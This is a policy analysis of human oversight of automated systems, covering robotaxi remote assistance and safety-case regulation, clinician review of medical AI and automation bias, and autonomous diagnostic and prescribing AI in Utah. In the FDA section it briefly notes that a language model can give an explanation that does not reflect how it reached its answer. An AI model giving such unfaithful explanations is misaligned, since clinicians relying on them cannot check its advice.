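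Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages, so that they cross dead signals with less hesitation and without asking a person. That may well be safer, given that the cars already knew the rule, but it doesn't help with events nobody has planned for. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman calls on regulators to require proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary, which at least ties the size of the fleet to the number of staff available.

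### Staffing rules in Germany and China

Since a 2021 amendment, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the vehicle can't continue within the law, it has to come to a safe stop by itself and offer the supervisor possible ways to go on. The supervisor judges these proposals but doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. The Act doesn't specify how many vehicles one person may supervise.

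China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis to run if there is at least one remote safety worker for every three cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty, about fourteen times as many as Waymo had in February 2026.

The gap exists partly because the remote staff do different jobs. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, remote operators at Baidu's Apollo Go and at WeRide can drive the cars themselves, and a person can't drive many cars at once. An operator with three cars still couldn't brake in an emergency, because she couldn't watch three roads closely enough. The ratio does shorten the wait for help when many cars stop at once. In a power cut, a Chinese operator would have three stopped cars to deal with and a Waymo agent would have 43. But the extra staff are expensive on every other day, and the cost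 doesn't fall as the software improves. Germany's rule, by contrast, lets a company hire according to how often its cars need help.

### A safety case in place of a watcher

When no person supervises each trip, someone has to check the evidence that the driving system is safe across all trips. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts that provide for this check on automated driving systems at level 3 and above, the first of their kind worldwide. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, may write into their own law.

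Neither text is binding yet. UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of the governments object.

Both texts require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The standard is also vague. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guidance note, would have each manufacturer explain how it has applied the concept, with no method counting as better than another. A manufacturer may compare the car with a model of an ideal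 driver, or define good behaviour directly. Waymo compared its car with a modelled driver when it estimated how an attentive driver would have fared in the Santa Monica crash. A company that builds the model can slow the modelled driver's reactions without anyone outside noticing, so a regulator has to examine the model as closely as the car.

The manufacturer uses a safety case to prove that it meets the standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. In an invented example, the claim might be that the car crosses junctions safely when the signals are dead. The argument would be that it treats them as four-way stops and asks for help when in doubt. The evidence would come from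 simulation, test tracks and real roads, because no single method is enough, as Gardner explains in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). A careful reader would ask how long the car waits for an answer if every signal in the district fails. If a regulator had asked Waymo that question in 2025, it might have found the weakness before the power cut.

Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and dealing with risks over the life of the product. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety incidents and failures, and every car must carry a recorder. The European Union already asks for much of this. Its rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, require a safety management system and documents showing that the automated system is free of unreasonable risk. The AI Act leaves cars to these vehicle rules.

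The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft to inform its position, including on any future domestic rules. A document NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October lists remote assistance and safety cases among its "potential chapters" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). China told the group that its national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

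Unlike a human watcher, a safety case can cover thousands of simulated near misses, isn't subject to fatigue, and can reveal flaws that engineers can then fix in every car at once. Its weakness is situations that nobody anticipated. A person in the driving seat has some chance of handling these, whereas a safety case offers no protection until monitoring reveals the gap after the first few failures.

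### Waymo's record on the road

The school bus cases show most clearly how well monitoring closes such gaps. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It refused a request from the Austin schools to suspend service, and in December it made the update a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

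On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said that every car had it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. The problem may now be solved, but solving it would have taken months, during which children were boarding buses.

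Waymo's crash figures are much better than this episode suggests. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles it had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The newest comparison covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026 and shows 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*.

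Such a comparison divides the company's crashes by its miles and compares the result with a human rate for the same places. The human rate is harder to get right because police never hear of many minor crashes. Analysts have to estimate how many are missing, and too high an estimate makes the cars look safer than they are. Waymo also ran the comparison itself. Still, only a very large error in the human rate would close a gap of 82%.

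Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die in crashes, or roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, too few to measure a difference with any confidence. The comparison also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a school bus while children are boarding.

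In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of behaviour of this kind. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that cars had driven into stretches closed for roadworks, although Waymo had recalled its software in June for letting them do so. Fortune adds that one car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It has since paused driverless freeway trips across the country.

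The state changed the conditions under which the cars may drive, rather than requiring a safety driver. Experience with Uber and Tesla gives little reason to think a safety driver would help much on a motorway. Waymo's taxis stayed on city streets, where they were still giving more than half a million rides a week.

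## Medical AI whose output a clinician reviews

In most medical uses of AI, software suggests a diagnosis, a drug or a further test, and a doctor, nurse or other qualified person accepts the suggestion, changes it or ignores it. This clinician is in the loop for the patient's treatment because nothing happens until she acts. Unlike a driver who has to take over a car, she usually has minutes or hours to decide, has trained for years in the work she is checking, and can often order another test.

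Clinicians' review of medical AI ought to work better than drivers' supervision of automated cars, and American law partly relies on that review. In experiments, clinicians catch some of the software's errors but miss many others.

### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, corrects one issued three weeks earlier, which replaced guidance from 2022. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 text, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued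 that it imposed conditions the statute didn't contain.

Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgment.
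4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that flags a possible bleed on a head scan fails the first criterion, however carefully the radiologist checks it. Software that advises patients fails the third, and software that gives one specific answer instead of options normally does too. However, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules for single-answer software where only one option is clinically appropriate.

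The fourth criterion contains the main argument for leaving software to the clinician's judgment. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested the algorithm, and on which patients. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and which ones are missing.

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when someone has to act urgently. One of its examples is a program that reads the record of a patient with kidney failure and lists treatment options from practice guidelines, showing how the patient matches the criteria for each. The FDA doesn't consider this program a device. It does consider a program a device if it analyses a patient's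 medical information for signs of sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm, even if it reads the same kind of record.

It can be hard to tell whether software counts as a medical device. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid the device rules, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA gives no general cut-off, so a developer whose software predicts an event in the next week has to guess whether the rules apply. In another example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram, but the developer doesn't disclose which facts it uses or which of them influenced the recommendation. That software is a device even though the doctor has plenty of time, because the doctor can't examine the basis for the recommendation.

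It makes sense for a regulator to review time-critical software, because its examination of the evidence can replace some of the checking that clinicians have no time to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an outside test of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

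The exemption is harder to defend because it depends on whether a clinician *could* review the advice, not on how many errors she catches. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a company can't lower a system's tier by adding a reviewer. American law comes close to allowing this, provided that the reviewer has enough time and information. That is reasonable for software that looks up a guideline, since the clinician could check the guideline herself. But a language model can produce an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and it is doubtful that anyone can review the basis of such advice.

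### State laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

Some American states require a clinician's decision before a health insurer can deny care as medically unnecessary, however good the insurer's software is. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, insurers' software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. Texas barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials from September 2025, and an Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial from July 2026.

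California's law doesn't stop software from approving care, which is sensible because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. But requiring a doctor to decide on denials doesn't ensure that the doctor exercises judgment. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, an account that Cigna disputed. State insurance laws also don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law generally overrides state law in those cases.

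Illinois went further with therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A licensed therapist may use it for administrative work, and must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a related law the same year. Accuracy is only part of the reason for these rules, since legislators may also want a person to be accountable for the treatment.

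### Wrong suggestions in test cases

Researchers can most easily measure how reviewers respond to errors by planting errors themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were correct for all 10 mammograms in the initial training set and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

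| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong, and they departed from nearly 18% of the correct suggestions. By the error formula, their review would have improved on the software alone only if the software was wrong more than about 28% of the time, or about 51% for the inexperienced group. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because any departure from the right grade counts as an error, even when both grades lead to a biopsy. Software that is wrong on 30% of images is also much worse than a hospital would buy.

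Experts may find it easier than inexperienced readers to dismiss false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

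Reviewers also have to notice what the software leaves out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at fewer places and for less time. An alert directs the reader's attention to something she can judge, but without one she has to search the whole image as if she had no software.

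Written cases test a different skill, which is combining a patient's history, symptoms and results into a diagnosis. Sánchez found one randomised trial of this skill that met the review's criteria. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. It could have raised the doctors' scores considerably, but they rejected, misunderstood or never asked for many of its better answers. The comparison favours the model, however, because each case came as a finished written summary, whereas in a clinic somebody has to ask the right questions and examine the patient first.

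Sánchez also cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model, so the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires may not be enough to prevent it.

### Real patients in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes as she types. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can choose to read. A red alert marks a serious concern and interrupts her. She must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

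In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians. Independent physicians who rated the notes from a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when the clinician had the tool, or roughly one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

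The physicians judged only the notes, and a tool that reminds people to record more can improve notes without improving care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) was a later, larger test of patients' health. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. This makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible. The notes improved again,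 as did experts' ratings of the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in them.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Much of the potential benefit was therefore lost after the alert reached the clinician.

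Average results can hide rare cases in which the tool helps a clinician catch a serious problem. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child with a possible heart problem whom she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases may be the best reason to have the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital stays and deaths.

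### A second examination in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that avoided the problem of judging care from notes. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient before comparing the two versions of the worker's plan. For most patients, the physician didn't know which version came first.

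The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. After the AI's comments, that share was 0.9 percentage points lower, which is indistinguishable from no change. Yet the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of visits that the AI had helped them give better care.

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The study's figures imply that workers adopted 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so their review barely filtered the advice. The researchers had trained them to treat it as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. (The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and the researchers used another AI model to sort the suggestions.)

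People can also mishandle good advice. In one case, a health worker received advice from the model to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient turned out to have malaria, so the drug happened to be right.

Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of these patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower with AI assistance. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw an improvement of about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The academics may have been better judges, particularly of high blood pressure, where the AI prompted more treatment. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and knew things that were not in the notes. The error reductions in the first Nairobi study also came from reading notes, which is a reason to discount them.

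### Why the order of opinions matters

AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement. The clinician makes a plan and the software reviews it. The error formula still applies, but *e* is now the clinician's error rate, *d* is the share of her errors that she corrects after an alert, and *f* is the share of her correct plans that she makes wrong by following a bad alert. The reversal helps because the clinician's first plan is often wrong. Suppose 30% of plans contain an error, alerts lead the clinician to correct 30% of those, and bad alerts make 2% of the correct plans wrong. The error rate then falls to 22.4%.

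The clinician also commits to a view before she sees the AI's. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the radiologists saw a suggested grade with each image, and a wrong suggestion could influence how they read it.

Writing the plan first isn't enough by itself, because the Nigerian health workers did that too. But the model commented on almost every plan, and the workers lacked the training to sort good comments from bad. Penda's tool interrupts only for serious problems. Its developers found that clinicians began to ignore alerts when the threshold was too low, so they stopped the model from raising red alerts over minor gaps in a patient's history. Most red alerts were sound, so a clinician who followed them all would usually have been right. The two studies measured good advice differently, so they don't show how much of the contrast is due to selectivity.

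Penda first planned to check the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, and responds in under three seconds on average.

Even good alerts help only if clinicians act on them. In the first month of the 2025 rollout, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those without it. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the rate of unresolved problems fell substantially. Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians were probably learning from the alerts. The 2026 trial added no such incentives, which may partly explain its weaker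 result, although the two studies also measured different things.

This arrangement doesn't solve the problem of omissions, because a clinician who comes to rely on alerts may take a green tick as proof that she has missed nothing. The readers likewise searched less carefully when the AI marked no cancer.

### Losing the skill to check

During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The doctor can look at each one immediately, so a false alarm does little harm. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer, and in the first the gain came mainly from small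 growths.

Doctors who use the software may become worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software, comparing colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and a change in the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the drop. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal rather than an established effect.

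If the drop is real, the harm it does depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose they find adenomas in 14 more patients per 100 with it and, once they are used to it, in 6 fewer per 100 without it. They then find adenomas in more patients overall if the software is on for more than about 30% of procedures. With the smaller gain in the second trial, the threshold is about 40%. These numbers come from different hospitals and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a hospital that uses the software nearly all the time still finds adenomas in more patients than if it had never adopted it.

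The loss is more serious for oversight, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also less likely to notice one that the software misses. Bainbridge recommended that plant operators get regular practice running the plant by hand. A hospital could switch the software off for some sessions, which would also show whether its doctors' skills were fading. If the software helped there as much as it did in the first trial, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients during those sessions.

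## Medical AI allowed to act without a clinician

Clinicians in these experiments missed many of the software's errors and rejected much of its good advice, so some tasks may not need their review. Regulators have already dropped some or all of the review requirement in a few places.

### An eye test that refers patients by itself

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes full or partial vision loss in more than 24,000 Americans each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), a device that checks for the condition in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

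The device is for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. A clinic staff member, who needs about four hours of training, takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are good enough and, if they aren't, prompts staff to retake them or use eye drops to widen the pupils. Another checks for signs of damage, such as small bleeds, and reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. If so, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, who decides on treatment. If not, the patient should be tested again in a year.

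Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. They compared the device's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which had wider photographs and a second type of scan. (One of the affiliations listed on the paper is IDx, the maker.) They could compare the two for 819 people:

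| | Retinopathy, according to the reading centre | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Device: detected** | 173 | 65 |
| **Device: not detected** | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the device cleared, was 90.7%. The trial's targets were 85% and 82.5%. About one in four referrals was unnecessary. The 25 missed cases matter more than unnecessary visits to a specialist, but the device found 37 of the 38 people whose sight was under threat. Most of those it missed had milder disease, which another test a year later might still catch in time.

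It's hard to see who could usefully have reviewed these results. Family doctors are rarely trained to read retinal images, so their *d* in the error formula would be low. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same grading standard identified.

### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The software also gave radiologists decision support as they read.

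MASAI is a large-scale example of selective referral. A radiologist was still in the loop for every woman's result, but nobody reviewed the AI's choice between one reader and two.

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. At that rate, 1,000 mammograms take about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000. Sánchez reports that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 women.

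Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers isn't necessarily good news. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which come to light between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The main worry was that halving the number of readings for most scans would let many more cancers through, and the trial makes that unlikely.

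The rule's effect also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a screening model on past mammograms. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87.1% scored 10 with the older version and 93.5% with the newer. MASAI used version 1.7. Under its rule, an update like this would halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist sees, from 12.9% to 6.5%, but a screening programme can't assume that every update will be an improvement. With both versions, about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the earlier screening, so a second careful look at high-scoring mammograms may find cancers that two ordinary readings had missed.

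### Normal chest X-rays

In March 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European certification for ChestLink, which writes reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It does this only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and all others go to a radiologist. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* reasonably calls this "partial autonomy".

How much work ChestLink saves depends on the patients. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish test on X-rays of 1,529 patients from emergency departments and outpatient clinics. Radiologists judged 429 normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of these, or 7.8% of all the films. In Oxipit (2022), the company reports a Finnish test on 10,000 primary care X-rays. The software cleared about a third of the normal films (specificity 36.4%), wrongly cleared about two in every thousand abnormal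 ones (sensitivity 99.8%), and missed no critical finding. If 80% of films are normal, as they might be in primary care, the software would take over about 29% of the reporting.

Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages. It first runs the software on a hospital's own past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, and compares the results with the radiologists' reports to see what share of the films the software could clear there. After installation, the company checks the software's work before letting it run alone, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*.

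### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The eye test and the X-ray software only describe what is in an image. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, a treatment decision that state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which it agrees not to enforce particular rules against a company while the company tests a product.

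Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests she should have. If it finds no problem, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal that worries them. The fee is $4.

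The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists pain management drugs, attention deficit disorder drugs and injectables as excluded, although the approved list includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

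Doctors' review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts, including Becker's, put the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make that phase much longer.

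Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. Suing may still be difficult in practice. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* criticized the company's terms of service, which they said cap damages and require individual arbitration.

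### What the pilot has found

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. Per 100 cases, the AI would have renewed about six prescriptions that a doctor wasn't ready to approve and referred about nine that a doctor thought it could have handled.

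The doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. According to later data that journalists obtained from the state, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Doctronic says it knows of no harm to patients and that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time.

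In October, Utah's pilot, though famous for removing the doctor, still required a doctor to approve every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Checking the first 250 patients can reveal a common mistake but would probably miss a rare one. If one renewal in 1,000 did serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of no such case in the first 250 and a 29% chance of none in the first 1,250. The 250 patients also average little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. If doctors would still question 9% of renewals in the third phase, 1,000 renewals would include 90 doubtful ones. A 10% sample would contain about nine of them, and patients would already have the pills by the time of the review.

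The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It did later drop two drugs from the list.

In October it approved three more pilots. Nolla Health's goes further than Doctronic's by letting AI write first prescriptions, for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, then reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then reviews at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The other two companies, one of which will renew prescriptions for chronic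 conditions, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

### Federal law on AI prescribing

The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, strictly speaking, neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. The FDA's position is odd because its own test for decision support doesn't exempt software that advises patients directly from device regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

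In January 2025, David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would fill the gap by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, provided that the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. Doctronic has state authorisation but, as far as is publicly known, the FDA has not approved, cleared or authorised it.

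### Four conditions

All four systems have a limited task and pass doubtful cases to a person. They differ more in how well anyone knew their error rates before release.

| | Task | Evidence on errors before release | If in doubt | How review shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR** | Detect one eye disease | Trial against a specialist reading centre | Repeat the photographs; refer positives to a specialist | No routine review after authorisation |
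| **MASAI** | Choose one reader or two | Tests on past mammograms, then a randomised trial | Second radiologist | From two readings to one, for lower scores |
| **ChestLink** | Report normal X-rays | Tests on past X-rays | Radiologist reads the film | Tests on each hospital's films, then release |
| **Doctronic** | Renew existing prescriptions | 500 urgent-care cases, a different task | Doctor decides | All, then all afterwards, then 5–10% |

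The error rate can be measured on a narrow task because the right answer can be defined. In the eye trial, the reading centre could determine whether each person had retinopathy. Prescription renewals have no such standard, only another doctor's opinion. Doctronic's main evidence at launch was a company study in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of urgent-care consultations. The study provides little evidence about whether the system would notice that someone who had taken a drug for three years should stop.

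Referral works as a default because an unnecessary one is easy to correct and takes little time, such as a morning at an eye specialist. Referral is less safe for prescriptions, since a patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills while waiting for a doctor is also at risk. As with remote assistance for cars, nobody reviews a mistake that the software doesn't refer. The eye test missed 25 people, who received the same reassuring result as the 556 it correctly cleared.

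Staged release makes most sense when a company has to meet a set standard before each reduction in review. The Doctronic agreement lists measures to track, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark, and its phases depend on the number of patients. Two of the newer pilots improve on this by requiring written approval, which means a regulator has to look at the results and can refuse.

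### Patients unlike those in the trial

The main technical objection is that a measured error rate applies only to the patients, cameras and grading rules of the study that produced it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch test of IDx-DR on people with type 2 diabetes. In the same patients, the device's sensitivity for the same disease was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. For sight-threatening disease it was about 62–64%, far below the 97% in the American trial.

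The trial's analysis also left out some of the people who are hardest to test. Of the 73 participants who couldn't be analysed, 48% had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the rest. The device couldn't produce a result for 33 people, ten of whom had retinopathy. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would miss these cases, so clinics should send patients without a result to a specialist.

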